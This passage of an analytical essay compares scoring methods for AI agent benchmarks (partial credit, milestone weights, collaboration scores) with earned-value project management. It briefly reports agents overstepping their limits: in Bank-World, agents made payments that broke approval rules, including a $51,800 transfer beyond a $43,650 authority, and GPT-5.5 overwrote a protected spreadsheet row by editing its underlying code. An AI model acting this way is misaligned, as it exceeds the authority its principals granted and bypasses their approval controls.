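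Chong and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add a measure that rewards early progress. In one scenario, Mistral Nemo scored 0.88 on it and GPT-5 scored 0.61, although both ended with the same progress per turn. GPT-5 had asked clarifying questions before using any tools, which many users would prefer.

None of these four scores shows which member of a team reached a milestone. MultiAgentBench, a benchmark for agent teams, measures that separately with its milestone KPI.

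### The same run under each score

Suppose a team of agents has to pay a supplier. There are five milestones, worth one point each: finding the invoice, checking it against the order, getting a manager's approval, making the payment and sending a confirmation. The team finds and checks the invoice and pays the right amount. It asks for the manager's approval only after paying, and the manager grants it. The team never sends the confirmation.

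| Score | Closest crediting rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final-outcome score | 0/100 for the whole task | 0 |
| AgentBoard's progress rate | Equally weighted milestones | 0.80 |
| TheAgentCompany's score | Half weighted milestones, half 0/100 | 0.40 |
| ToolSandbox, if payment must follow approval | Weighted milestones in a fixed order | 0.60 |
| ToolSandbox, if unapproved payment is a minefield | None | 0 |
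| MaxProgressRate@k, this attempt only | Equally weighted milestones | 0.80 |
| MaxProgressRate@k, if another attempt was perfect | None | 1.00 |

ToolSandbox gives 0.60 because its program can match either the approval or the payment in the required order, but not both. The other differences come from the bonus for finishing, the minefield and the choice of the best attempt.

Real agents make this mistake. In nine Bank-World tasks that Rupawalla audited, agents broke the approval rules in 41 of the 255 attempts in which they made a payment. In one of these attempts, Gemini transferred $51,800 when it had authority for only $43,650, even though it could see that its revised request was still pending. Bank-World gives all 41 attempts zero because approval is mandatory. The same run could therefore score 0.80 or zero, depending on whether the designer anticipated the forbidden action.

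### Whether partial scores separate systems better

The best agent in OSWorld 2.0 completed 20.6% of 108 tasks. If the tasks are a random sample of similar work, the standard error (the typical error due to chance) is √(0.206 × 0.794 / 108), or about 3.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 13% to 28%.

According to *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026), when two systems attempt the same tasks, a standard test at the 5% level can reject equal success rates only if they get different results on at least six tasks. If they differ on exactly six, the same system must win them all. On a 48-task benchmark, six tasks are 12.5 percentage points. MAC-Bench has 48 tasks and its best system resolved three, so with one run per task, its success rates can't show that any system is better than another. LongHorizon-Harness completed six more tasks than the model alone, but that reaches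 the minimum only if it also completed the three tasks that the model completed without it.

Partial scores usually vary less than pass-or-fail scores, since many runs fall between 0 and 1. For a given average m, a pass-or-fail score has a variance of m(1 − m), the highest possible for any score between 0 and 1. But on hard tasks the average partial score is much higher than the success rate, which can make partial scores vary more. Partial scoring also changes the gap between systems. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that the ratio of the spread between models to the noise was a better guide to whether a benchmark leads developers to the right decision than either measure alone. Neither was a good guide on its own.

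In Bank-World, partial credit barely reduced the noise. The 95% intervals averaged about 27 points wide for both partial scores and pass rates, partly because only 130 of the 1,600 attempts earned a score between zero and full marks. Partial credit still helped a little. On tasks without further instructions, it widened GPT-6.1 Sol's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 from 13 points to 20, enough to support one more difference between models than the pass rate did.

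On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 7.6 points on completed tasks but by only 5.3 on partial scores. The partial score separates the two models better only if its standard error is at least 30% smaller than the completion score's. That is unlikely because GPT-5.5's partial scores vary a lot, with about 19% of its runs scoring zero and 13% getting full marks. Even if all the runs in between had identical scores, the lead would be about 1.5 standard errors on either measure. This calculation treats the two models' results as independent, and comparing them task by task could help the partial score more than the completion score.

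Milestone scores clearly help in comparing weaker models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led MiniMax M3 by 3.7 points on completed tasks and by 19.2 on partial scores. Even if scores vary as much as these averages allow, the lead on partial scores is about three standard errors, while the lead on completed tasks is only about one. Milestones helped most here where both models rarely finished but one got much further, and less where both got about equally far and differed mainly in how often they finished.

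Studies of other agents are also mixed. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) compared robot control programs using partial credit and pass-or-fail results from the same trials. Partial credit required fewer trials on average and ranked all the programs. In *CivBench* (2026), models play the strategy game Civilization VI. Of 13 measures, 11 failed to separate the models, including the number of cities at turns 50, 100, 150 and 200. Exploration by turn 100 did differ between models, although each model played few games.

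### Milestones that succeed or fail together

Ten milestones give ten times as much information as one only if they are independent, and milestones in the same task rarely are. If n milestones vary equally and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the scores on nine milestones have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, they provide as much information as 1.8 independent milestones. Tripling the number of milestones to 27 raises this effective number only to 1.9. With a correlation of 0.2, the original nine would be equivalent to about 3.5 independent milestones.

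Long tasks make strong correlations between milestones likely. Tasks in *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) average 9.2 subgoals, and the agent has to complete the earlier ones before it can attempt the later ones. The scoring in *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, strengthens the correlation by automatically failing a requirement if one of its prerequisites fails. In a strict chain, the partial score shows only how far the run got before it stopped, which is more information than a pass or fail gives but much less than nine independent tests would give.

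Ignoring correlation makes a score look more precise than it is. Chong and colleagues estimate how much an LLM judge's uncertainty affects a run's score, and their formula treats the verdicts on different milestones as independent. If a judge is evenly split on five milestones, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.22, but the true figure is 0.50 if one misunderstanding affects all five verdicts.

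Extra milestones also can't replace extra tasks. A team may be good at calendars and bad at spreadsheets, and splitting the calendar task into 50 steps doesn't measure how well the team handles spreadsheets.

### Where the weights come from

Critics can fairly call equal weights arbitrary. In the egg task, opening the fridge earns as much as cleaning the egg. If the designer had split the cleaning into turning on the tap and rinsing, its share of the score would have risen from a quarter to two-fifths with no change in the work. In a project, by contrast, splitting a work package also splits its budget, so the total for that work stays the same.

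How designers average results can also change the weights. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) reports three kinds of partial score for web agents whose milestones contain several smaller checks. If an agent passes the only check in one milestone and three of the nine checks in another, it has completed 50% of the milestones and 40% of the checks, and the average share of checks passed per milestone is 67%. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, pools the milestones from all its tasks, so a task with eight milestones counts twice as much as one with four.

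Xu and colleagues based their points on importance, but some of their weights reflect effort. In one task, the agent installs a database program. Downloading the code is worth one point, building the program three and starting the server two. Building earns the most because it requires a change to a configuration file. This is close to weighting by budgeted cost. A team that only downloads the code earns 17% of these points, instead of the 33% it would earn with equal weights. But uneven weights can also give a misleading picture of what models can do, which is partly why Ma and colleagues replaced the subgoals in an existing science benchmark.

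Designers could copy project managers more closely by timing skilled people on each milestone and setting the milestone weights from those times before any agent runs. None of the four scoring systems does this. Like earned value, these weights would not measure how useful the result was.

If the score is only for ranking systems, designers can test whether the weights matter by scoring the same runs with several sets of weights and comparing the rankings. When milestones are strongly correlated, extra milestones add less, but the choice of weights also matters less, because a team that does well on one milestone will tend to do well on the others.

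## The case for scoring collaboration separately

If one agent in the supplier-payment team had found, checked and paid the invoice while the others only sent greetings, every score in the table would be the same, because a pass or a list of milestones records what a team achieved regardless of who did the work. A well-coordinated team can also fail because no member can do the hardest part of the task.

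Some designers want to score collaboration separately because these two teams need different remedies. The first needs fewer members or a better division of labour, and the second needs a better model. *CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds that many failures arise between agents, which misread their partners' intentions, lose track of shared progress and leave misunderstandings unrepaired. A developer who tested each agent alone would find none of these failures.

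### Rating communication and planning

*MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested teams of agents in six scenarios. In four of them, the agents share a goal: writing a research proposal, building a structure in the video game Minecraft, finding out why a database is slow, or writing software. In the other two, their goals conflict. In one, two buyers bargain with two sellers, and in the other, the party game Werewolf, villagers try to identify the werewolves hidden among them. The five models tested are old by now: three versions of Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini.

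Each team receives a task score for its result, which comes from fixed rules in some scenarios and from an LLM judge in others. It also receives a coordination score, which is the average of two ratings by an LLM judge:

coordination score = (communication rating + planning rating) / 2

The judge rates communication based on the task, the agents' profiles and their messages. It rates planning on how well the agents organised the work, kept to their roles and adapted. The published scores are these five-point ratings multiplied by 20, so a perfect score is 100. A team that exchanges no messages gets zero for communication.

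Two Werewolf games show what such ratings are meant to detect. In the first, GPT-4o played the Seer, a villager who can check one player's identity each night. The Seer identified a werewolf on the first night but told nobody, to avoid becoming a target. When the werewolves attacked the Seer, the Witch, also played by GPT-4o, kept her antidote for later instead of saving the Seer, and the villagers lost. In the second game, villagers running on Llama 3.3 70B lost their Guard on the first night, but their Seer announced what she had found, the others voted accordingly, and they won. A task score records only a loss and a win, so a developer would have to read the transcripts to learn that the first team had the information it needed but never shared it.

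The widest gap between the two scores is in Minecraft. Teams running on Llama 3.1 70B had the highest coordination score of the five models, 75.00, and the lowest task score, 0.21. GPT-4o mini scored 61.50 for coordination and 33.60 for the task. Zhu and colleagues conclude that coordination can't make up for an inability to do the work. If they are right, the separate score was useful because it showed that the team's problem was building, not teamwork. But the scores would look the same if the judge had rated plans highly just for being fluent, even when they produced no results. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to check the judge's ratings against the Minecraft transcripts.

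### Five models in six scenarios

If good coordination helps teams succeed, models with higher coordination scores should tend to have higher task scores. The correlations below are recomputed from the published averages for the five models.

| Scenario | Correlation of task and coordination scores | Model with the highest score on both |
|---|---|---|
| Research | −0.12 | None |
| Minecraft | −0.33 | None |
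| Database | +0.18 | None |
| Coding | −0.92 | None |
| Bargaining | +0.41 | GPT-4o mini |
| Werewolf | +0.61 | Llama 3.3 70B |

In coding, the models rated highest for teamwork wrote the worst software, but five data points are weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval for Werewolf runs from about −0.6 to almost +1, so the true relationship could be strong in either direction. The coding interval excludes zero, but if the two scores were unrelated in all six scenarios, at least one interval would still exclude zero by chance about a quarter of the time.

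The caption to the published results calls the coordination score "a good indicator" for the task score, citing three scenarios in which the same model leads on both. In the results themselves, this happens in only two of the six scenarios. If the scores were unrelated, it would happen in two or more about a third of the time. The main text more cautiously calls the relationship complex.

The database correlation is also hard to interpret because the task scores are so close to guessing that they can't show whether coordination helped. A team on this task names two of five possible causes and is correct if either one is right, so guessing at random would succeed 40% of the time. Two of the five models scored lower than that.

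Zhu and colleagues also had six people rate teams in 60 games of Werewolf, with two people rating each game. Their average ratings were mostly close to the judge's. The largest difference was for GPT-4o mini, where people rated communication at 3.61 and the judge rated it at 3.00. With the human ratings, the Werewolf correlation is +0.57 instead of +0.61, so the choice of rater hardly matters in that game. Nobody has done the same for Minecraft or coding, where the judge's ratings are more open to doubt.

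The two scores agreed better when the researchers compared ways of organising a team. In the research scenario, teams with a tree of managers and sub-managers had the lowest task score and the lowest coordination score. Planning by group discussion was also worst on every measure. The coordination score rose sharply between one agent and three, but part of that rise may come from how the score is defined, because a lone agent gets zero for communication. This also makes the coordination score unsuitable for comparing a team with a single agent.

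### Tracing which actions contributed

*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the overall rating with many small yes-or-no judgements. The benchmark is an online role-playing game with 100 tasks written by people and 100 variants generated by a language model. Each team has three to 20 agents with different skills, equipment and starting places. In each round, every agent takes one action, such as harvesting wood, making a tool, handing over an item or sending a chat message. No agent can see what the others observe or remember, so they have to coordinate by chat. A task allows 25 to 55 rounds. A program then checks whether the team succeeded and which of the task's checkpoints it reached.

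In the first task, a lumberjack, a woodworker and a wizard have to make a magic staff. One log makes four sticks, and the staff needs five sticks and a bead, so the team needs at least two logs. The wizard has the bead, and the lumberjack has the axe.

To measure collaboration, Shu and colleagues work backward from the result:

1. An LLM judge identifies the action that completed the task, here making the staff. This is the first entry on a list of contributing actions.
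2. The judge goes back one round at a time. For each action in that round, it decides whether the action helped to make possible anything already on the list. Making sticks goes on the list because the staff needs sticks, and handing over logs goes on because the sticks need logs.
3. When the judge reaches the first round, the researchers divide the number of actions on the list by the number of actions that all the agents took.

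Causal collaboration effectiveness (CCE) is the share of the agents' actions that the judge lists as helpful. In one successful run of the staff task, the three agents took 27 actions and the judge listed 12 of them, so CCE was 44.4%. The judge is told to include any action that was even somewhat helpful, so Shu and colleagues describe CCE as an upper bound on the share of useful actions. A failed run has a CCE of zero by definition.

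This method improves on a rating by giving the judge narrower questions. Whether catching shrimp enabled an agent to hand over shrimp is less subjective than whether a team deserves three or four points for planning. A human annotator labelled 84 actions from 11 tasks and agreed with the judge on 69 of them, which gives a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of 0.64. Two different judge models agreed with each other about as well, at 0.66 over 7,298 decisions. Because there was only one human annotator, these results don't show how often people would agree with each other.

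### What the average CCE combines

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average CCE, 0.320. Shu and colleagues interpret the CCE averages to mean that less than a third of even the best model's actions contributed to success, and that nearly 88% of DeepSeek's actions were wasted. Both statements are misleading because failed runs count as zeros in the averages. Dividing a model's average CCE by its success rate gives the average for its successful runs alone.

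| Model | Success rate | Partial score | CCE, all runs | CCE, successes only (judge: GPT-4.1) | Same (judge: Claude Sonnet 4) | Same (judge: Llama 4 Maverick) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 71.5% | 0.320 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.0% | 62.7% | 0.294 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.0% | 62.6% | 0.206 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20.0% | 43.5% | 0.125 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

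Shu and colleagues report the success-only figures for the first three models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and dividing gives the other figures. When DeepSeek's teams succeeded, about 63% of their actions contributed. The 88% comes mostly from the 80 tasks they failed.

When only successful tasks are counted, Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.653) moves ahead of Gemini 3 Flash (0.609). But each model succeeded on a different set of tasks, and DeepSeek's 20 successes were probably among the easier ones. A fairer comparison would use only the tasks that both models completed.

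The ranking on successes also depends on the judge, and the three judges produce three different orders. Claude Haiku is first when GPT-4.1 judges, third when Claude Sonnet 4 judges, and practically level with Gemini when Llama 4 Maverick judges. All three judges put the models in the same order on the overall average, which Shu and colleagues take as evidence that CCE is robust. But the success rates largely determine that order, and they come from the verifier, so they are the same whichever model judges.

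Giving failed runs a zero also prevents CCE from identifying teams that coordinated well but failed, which was half the reason for measuring collaboration. A team that gathered the wood, made the sticks and ran out of rounds just before making the staff gets the same CCE as a team that wandered about. Designers could trace back from the checkpoints a failed team reached, but CCE would then depend on the list of milestones.

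Teams that work quite differently can also have the same CCE. If three agents take the same number of actions and one does everything useful, CCE is at most a third. It is also a third if each agent wastes two-thirds of its actions. Shu and colleagues therefore define a second figure, the share of each agent's actions that contributed.

Designers can score collaboration without a judge if they know what good teamwork on a task looks like. *ForestBench* (2026) turns each run into a graph of the agents' roles and the links between them, then compares it with reference graphs. Matching roles and matching links each count for 40% of the similarity, and the overall shape counts for 20%. Once the graph exists, the comparison needs no language model and always gives the same answer. However, a team that finds a good arrangement nobody anticipated may score badly because it doesn't match the references.

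### Comparing a team with one agent

AgentWorld also has a simpler test of whether collaboration helps. Shu and colleagues gave all the roles and items to a single agent running on Gemini 3 Flash, which succeeded on 28.6% of the tasks, and compared this with the team's 52.0%. But they probably tested the single agent on the set of 35 tasks they used for other experiments, because 28.6% is impossible with 100 tasks and matches 10 successes out of 35. The team succeeded on 19 of those 35 tasks (54.3%), so the fair comparison is probably 19 against 10.

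Some of this gain may come from having more agents. Each agent takes one action per round, so a team of three can take three times as many actions as a single agent in the same number of rounds. Communication clearly mattered too. Teams that couldn't send messages succeeded on only 22.9% of tasks, and a plan written by people didn't help them. When one agent could read every message and direct the others, success rose to 60.0%. These comparisons measure what collaboration adds without anyone rating it, but they don't measure how well a particular run went.

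Teams of agents that chose their actions at random succeeded on 5.7% of the tasks, which would be two out of 35. So passing a task doesn't prove that the agents collaborated, even if the task was designed to require collaboration.

Sending more messages didn't mean better teamwork either. GPT-5 Mini's teams sent 44.1 messages per task and Gemini's sent 11.0, but Gemini's succeeded more often. Shu and colleagues classified 61 faulty messages by Gemini's agents. In 23 of them, the agent repeated old information or asked an outdated question, such as whether the sticks were ready after the wizard had finished the staff. In seven, it announced too early that the task was complete. This list would be more useful to a developer than a CCE of 0.320.

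### Finding tools that other agents hold

*DecArena* (Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues, 2026) measures collaboration directly. It connects between 10 and 1,000 agents in a network where each agent has its own tools and can contact only its neighbours. One agent receives a piece of text and must have it processed by a series of named tools. If it lacks a tool, it asks its neighbours, who can ask theirs. Every tool uses a secret key, so no agent can guess a result without reaching the tool's owner. A run succeeds only if the final output is exactly right.

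The collaboration score covers the required tools that belong to other agents:

collaboration score = (share requested + share whose results came back + share used correctly) / 3

This is a partial score with three milestones for each tool. It measures collaboration because the first agent can't reach any of the milestones alone. When the first agent owns all the tools, the run gets 100 automatically, so Cheng and colleagues recommend reporting such runs separately.

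Teams with almost the same collaboration score had very different success rates. When the researchers told agents to seek and offer help, the collaboration score was 37.6 and the success rate was 7.8%. When they let neighbouring agents exchange information about routes before the test, the collaboration score was 37.2 and the success rate was 33.8%. The main results put both methods under one base model, Qwen3.8 27B, but the fuller results assign several other rows of that list to different models, so the two methods may not have used the same one.

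A firmer comparison is between broadcasting, in which every agent forwards each request to all of its neighbours, and GraphHarness, the researchers' own method, which uses the warm-up exchange and past experience to choose which neighbours to ask. With Qwen3.8 27B, broadcasting had the better collaboration score (68.7 against 58.1) but the lower success rate (40.6% against 53.7%). This is possible because the formula gives a score of about 67 to a team that requests every tool and receives every result but uses none of them correctly, which is higher than GraphHarness scored with any model.

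The two measures conflicted for all three Qwen models that the researchers tested with both broadcasting and GraphHarness. For the other three models, broadcasting was better on both measures. Muse Glimmer 30B, for instance, succeeded on 72.8% of runs with broadcasting and 38.9% with GraphHarness. The Qwen teams may have had more trouble assembling the results that broadcasting brought in.

Collaboration and task success also diverged in training. Cheng and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B to imitate runs they had chosen for correct tool outputs, collaboration and efficiency. Its collaboration score rose from 14.9 to 49.5, while its success rate fell from 1.5% to 0.4%. The model had apparently learned to request tools and return results without learning to finish the task.

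When the researchers disrupted collaboration by adding three agents that sent every request to the least promising neighbour, GraphHarness's success rate dropped from 53.7% to 3.2% and its collaboration score dropped from 58.1 to 25.7. Poor collaboration can therefore make a team fail at a task like this. The results above show only that good collaboration, as this score defines it, isn't enough for success.

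### Teamwork as level of effort

Earned value's closest equivalent to a teamwork rating is level of effort, which automatically gives support work, such as managing the project, its planned credit. The comparison is an inference, but both can be high when the team has produced almost nothing, as the coordination score was in Minecraft. Unlike level of effort, which always gives full planned credit, a teamwork rating can be low if the judge finds the teamwork poor.

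Project managers can overstate progress if they combine credit for measurable work with credit for level-of-effort work. Suppose the plan called for 80 units of measurable work by today and the team has completed 40. The schedule performance index is 40/80, or 0.50. Adding 20 units of level-of-effort work to both totals raises it to 60/100, or 0.60, although the product is no further along.

Mixing would distort agent scores in the same way. If someone averaged the two MultiAgentBench scores for Minecraft, Llama 3.1 70B would get 37.6 and rank third of the five models, ahead of GPT-3.5 (34.3) and Llama 3.1 8B (30.3), even though both of those models built more than it did. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by publishing the scores side by side.

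Measures of cooperative behaviour have the same weakness when they count activity but not what it achieved. In one CollabSim experiment, a trading game, agents make shapes cheaply and have to trade for the ones they need. In a group of eight Llama 4 agents, the agents accepted every trade offer, but no agent completed its orders, and average wealth was 174. GPT-5.5's agents accepted only 31% of offers and ended with an average of 392. An agent that refuses bad offers may be the better partner, but its acceptance rate wouldn't show this.

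CCE and DecArena's score are less exposed to this problem, but only because they include the outcome they were supposed to be separate from. CCE is zero until the task succeeds, and a third of DecArena's score requires correct results.

### Whether collaboration has value apart from results

Defenders of final-outcome scores can object that a customer who receives the magic staff doesn't care whether the lumberjack stood idle. On their view, a collaboration score adds nothing when it matches the success rate, and the customer should go by the success rate when the two differ.

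Developers can argue that the collaboration score is meant for them, not for the customer, because it helps them decide what to fix. A team that fails to share a discovery needs a different repair from a team that makes no discovery. This claim is reasonable and can be tested, since acting on the score should raise the success rate. DecArena gives mixed evidence. Compared with agents that had no special help, GraphHarness raised both collaboration (from 27.5 to 58.1) and success (from 5.2% to 53.7%). Instructing agents to collaborate raised the collaboration score by 10 points but success by less than three percentage points.

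Reducing waste is another possible reason to score collaboration separately, since every idle agent costs money. CCE is useful here mainly for choosing which actions to examine first, because developers can already count tokens, rounds and messages directly, and can find out whether an agent is unnecessary by removing it.

The most interesting argument for scoring collaboration separately is that teamwork on one set of tasks might predict success on harder ones. A team that relies on one strong member should struggle when the work becomes too much for that member, while a team that shares the work should cope better. AgentWorld allows a rough check because its 100 variants require more items and start the agents farther apart. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, Claude Haiku had the highest CCE on successful runs and GPT-5 Mini had the lowest, but both models' success rates on the variants were 58%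 of their original rates. The figure was 46% for Gemini and 50% for DeepSeek. These results don't support the prediction, though four models are too few to settle the question.

The objection is weakest when a person belongs to the team. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares three runs of one flight change. An agent working alone booked the wrong cabin. The agent booked the right one when it worked with the passenger as an equal partner and also when the passenger led, but the passenger-led run took 50% more turns. Both successful runs left the same booking in the database, although the passenger had to do more work in the run they led.

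Some organisations also require collaboration as a safeguard, for example when a second person must approve a payment. But here too, the customer or the company cares about something specific, such as the number of questions or whether someone approved the payment, and a program can check that without a judge rating the teamwork.

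## Whether partial progress predicts completion

A buyer told that an agent team passed 80% of its milestones may assume the team had nearly finished. Project managers make a similar assumption when they forecast a project's final cost from its early results, and researchers have checked those forecasts against records of real contracts.

### How early a project's costs settle

The best-known check concerns the cost performance index (CPI), which is earned value divided by actual cost. In *Cost Performance Index Stability* (1993), Christensen and Heise examined 155 American defence contracts from 44 programmes, including aircraft, submarines, satellites and software. They called a contract's CPI stable from a given point if its highest and lowest values between then and the end of the contract differed by less than 0.2. CPI was stable on 134 contracts (86%) from the point where 20% of the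 work was complete, and on 153 from the halfway point. The other 21 contracts were not stable from the 20% point, although later accounts sometimes say that every contract was.

Much of this stability is arithmetic, because CPI is calculated from running totals. Suppose a project has completed 50 units of budgeted work at a cost of 62.5, for a CPI of 0.80. If it does the next 10 units exactly on budget, its CPI rises only to 60/72.5, or 0.83. When Christensen and Heise calculated CPI separately for each three-month period, it was stable on only 10 of the 155 contracts after the halfway point.

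The CPI also tended to fall, later declining on 16 of the 18 contracts that became stable at the 20% point. Christensen and Heise therefore treat a cost forecast based on CPI as a minimum. The A-12 attack aircraft had a CPI of 0.76 when it was 48% complete. To meet its budget, the contractor would have had to do the remaining work at a CPI of 1.22, or 1.6 times as efficiently. In *An Analysis of Cost Overruns on Defense Acquisition Contracts*, Christensen cites a Pentagon review of more than 500 contracts, which found that a contract over budget at 15% complete was highly unlikely to recover.

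A stable index can still give a poor forecast. According to *Analyzing Stability of Estimates at Completion*, Christensen found in 1996 that forecasts based on CPI stayed within 10% of the final cost only after work was about 50% complete, or 60% for development contracts. Henderson and Zwikael (2008) did not find that CPI generally stabilizes early. Early stability may be more typical of large defence contracts than of projects as a whole.

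Managers also use CPI to answer a different question from the buyer's. It helps them estimate what finishing will cost, assuming the project will finish.

### Projects that stall near the end

The evidence on finishing is less encouraging. Ford and Sterman (2003), in *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome*, describe projects that get to about 90% complete on schedule, then stall and take about twice as long as planned. A senior manager at one company told them its products took, on average, 225% of the projected time.

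In one of their cases, a semiconductor firm planned to develop a chip in 34 weeks. By the deadline the team had apparently completed 79% of the work. Then tests of the prototype revealed major problems, and the designers had to revise the chip. Tests of the second prototype found more problems. The team finished in week 81.

Ford and Sterman built a simulation to show how this happens. People check their finished work but miss some errors, so they pass faulty work to the next phase, which builds on it. When a later test exposes an error, the groups working on the two phases have to agree on a remedy, redo the original work and then redo whatever depended on it. Until the test, all of that work counted as complete. Running phases in parallel makes the problem worse, because people start from unfinished information and have less time for checking. The stall can occur even if the project has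 plenty of staff.

Abdel-Hamid (1988), in *Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management*, simulated a NASA software project and attributed the syndrome to a combination of underestimating the job and measuring progress imprecisely. For example, a team that expects 100 days of work will report 90% after completing 90 days' worth. If the job actually takes 150 days of work, the team is only 60% done, and its reports will stay near 90% while it discovers the rest.

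Both causes could affect milestone scores. A milestone may give credit for work that later proves faulty, or the list of milestones may leave out something that the finished product needs.

### Why the schedule index returns to 1

The schedule performance index (SPI), earned value divided by planned value, does not show whether a finished project was late. Planned value stops growing at the original deadline, when it reaches the total budget. Earned value eventually reaches the same total, so every project that finishes has an SPI of 1, however late it is.

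Walter Lipke proposed a correction called earned schedule in 2003. It divides the time the plan allowed for the work completed so far by the time that has actually passed. The table applies both measures to an invented project with a budget of 100, spread evenly over ten months.

| End of month | Earned value | Planned value | SPI | Earned schedule | Earned schedule / time passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
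| 10 | 80 | 100 | 0.80 | 8.0 months | 0.80 |
| 12 | 95 | 100 | 0.95 | 9.5 months | 0.79 |
| 15 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 10.0 months | 0.67 |

In month 12 the project is two months past its deadline, but its SPI is 0.95, close to the on-schedule value of 1. The time-based index falls as the delay grows. In week 81, the chip project's SPI would have been 1, while its time-based index would have been 34/81, or 0.42.

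In an agent benchmark, SPI cannot recover after the run ends, because nobody resumes the work. Under the same rule, the chip project would have been recorded as a failure with a partial score of 79%.

If agents resemble projects in this respect, their partial scores should rise early and stall before completion. The gap between partial and final scores should also be wider on long tasks, because errors have more time to spread. This prediction is inferred from project management, and its best test so far used single agents.

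### Partial scores and completion on OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0*, published in June 2026, consists of 108 computer tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as in the first version of the benchmark. To submit an expense claim in one task, the agent has to read the company's guide, find receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges and take the employee's details from an earlier claim. A new email can change the requirements while the agent works, and if the evidence is incomplete, it should ask the user, whose role is played by a language model. Before the designers accepted a task, two people completed it independently and checked that the milestones covered the main work.

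A run completes a task only if it passes every milestone, as the research group Epoch AI explains in its description of the benchmark. Completed runs therefore have a partial score of 100% and raise the average. Removing them shows how far the failed runs got:

average of failed runs = (partial score − completion rate) / (1 − completion rate)

The last column below comes from this formula. Each agent could take up to 500 steps. The first three could make several tool calls in one step, and the last two made one at a time.

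| Model | Partial score | Completed | Average of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.9% | 18.2% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.5% | 8.3% | 36% |
| MiniMax M3 | 22.3% | 4.6% | 19% |

Completion lags far behind partial progress, as predicted. But the average failed run earned less than half of its possible score, even though *OSWorld 2.0* calls strict completion the hard "last mile". Excluding the 19% of GPT-5.5's runs that scored zero, its unfinished runs still average only about 54%. Some of these may have stalled near 90%, but most can't have.

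GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 but completed fewer tasks, so partial progress predicted the wrong ranking on completion. The difference of about six completed tasks could be chance, and it also depends on the tool settings. When Opus 4.7 made one tool call per step, its partial score barely changed (49.1%), but it completed 13.9% of the tasks, only one task more than GPT-5.5.

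GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fail in different ways. GPT-5.5 often edits files and stored data directly instead of using the application. In a purchase-order task that neither model completed, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a protected row when it should have added the approved purchases below. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one manager's approval of a purchase.

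### Why 27 milestones are not 27 separate tests

If each of the 27 or so milestones in an OSWorld 2.0 task passed independently with a probability of 90%, a run would pass all of them with a probability of

0.9²⁷ = 0.058, or about 6%

If milestones were independent, an agent that passed each one 90% of the time would almost always fail the whole task. An agent that passed each one 54.8% of the time would succeed about once in 11 million runs. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in about one run in five, which would require a pass rate of about 94% per milestone under the same assumption.

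The milestones within a task must therefore tend to pass or fail together, partly because some tasks are easy for the agent and others are too hard. If they always passed or failed together, the completion rate would equal the partial score, 54.8%.

A simple model can estimate how strongly milestones in the same run are correlated. Suppose that each run has its own pass rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), and that the run's 27 milestones pass independently at that rate. The model reproduces both of Opus 4.8's scores when the correlation between two milestones in the same run is about 0.6. By the formula for the effective number of milestones, 27 of them then carry about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. This figure is only a rough guide, because the model treats every task as having 27 equally weighted milestones, which isn't the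 case.

A partial score of 54.8% is compatible with any completion rate from almost zero to 54.8%. To predict completion from the score, an evaluator needs to know which milestones fail together, and a published average doesn't show that.

### Longer tasks and more steps

Completion rates fall sharply as tasks get longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any task longer than that.

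This fits the prediction but doesn't confirm it, since compounding alone would produce the same decline. If milestones were independent and each passed 90% of the time, a system would complete 35% of tasks with 10 milestones and 1.5% of tasks with 40, while passing 90% of milestones on average in both cases. Evidence of a stall would have to come from partial scores that stay high on tasks agents can't complete.

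*OSWorld 2.0* reports that partial scores stay high, but another of its results suggests otherwise. It averages five models' partial scores on each task, and the average was below 30% on 76.3% of tasks that take people more than two hours, compared with 44.4% of tasks that take under half an hour. The averages include weak models, so the strongest models' scores may have dropped less on long tasks. Still, the typical agent was far from finishing most of the longest tasks, which looks more like a project that made little progress than one with the 90% syndrome.

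Agents also fail some short tasks because they work from occasional screenshots. On a hotel booking site, for example, a pop-up keeps moving, so its close button is somewhere else by the time the agent tries to click it.

A better test of the stall would measure the same run at several points. OSWorld 2.0 scores only the final state, but under three step limits. The figures below come from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, with the partial score before the completion rate.

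| Model | 150 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.7% / 13.0% | 49.5% / 13.0% | 49.5% / 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.3% / 4.6% | 39.8% / 13.0% | 49.1% / 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.0% / 4.6% | 35.8% / 6.5% | 41.5% / 8.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.1% / 1.9% | 14.4% / 4.6% | 22.1% / 4.6% |
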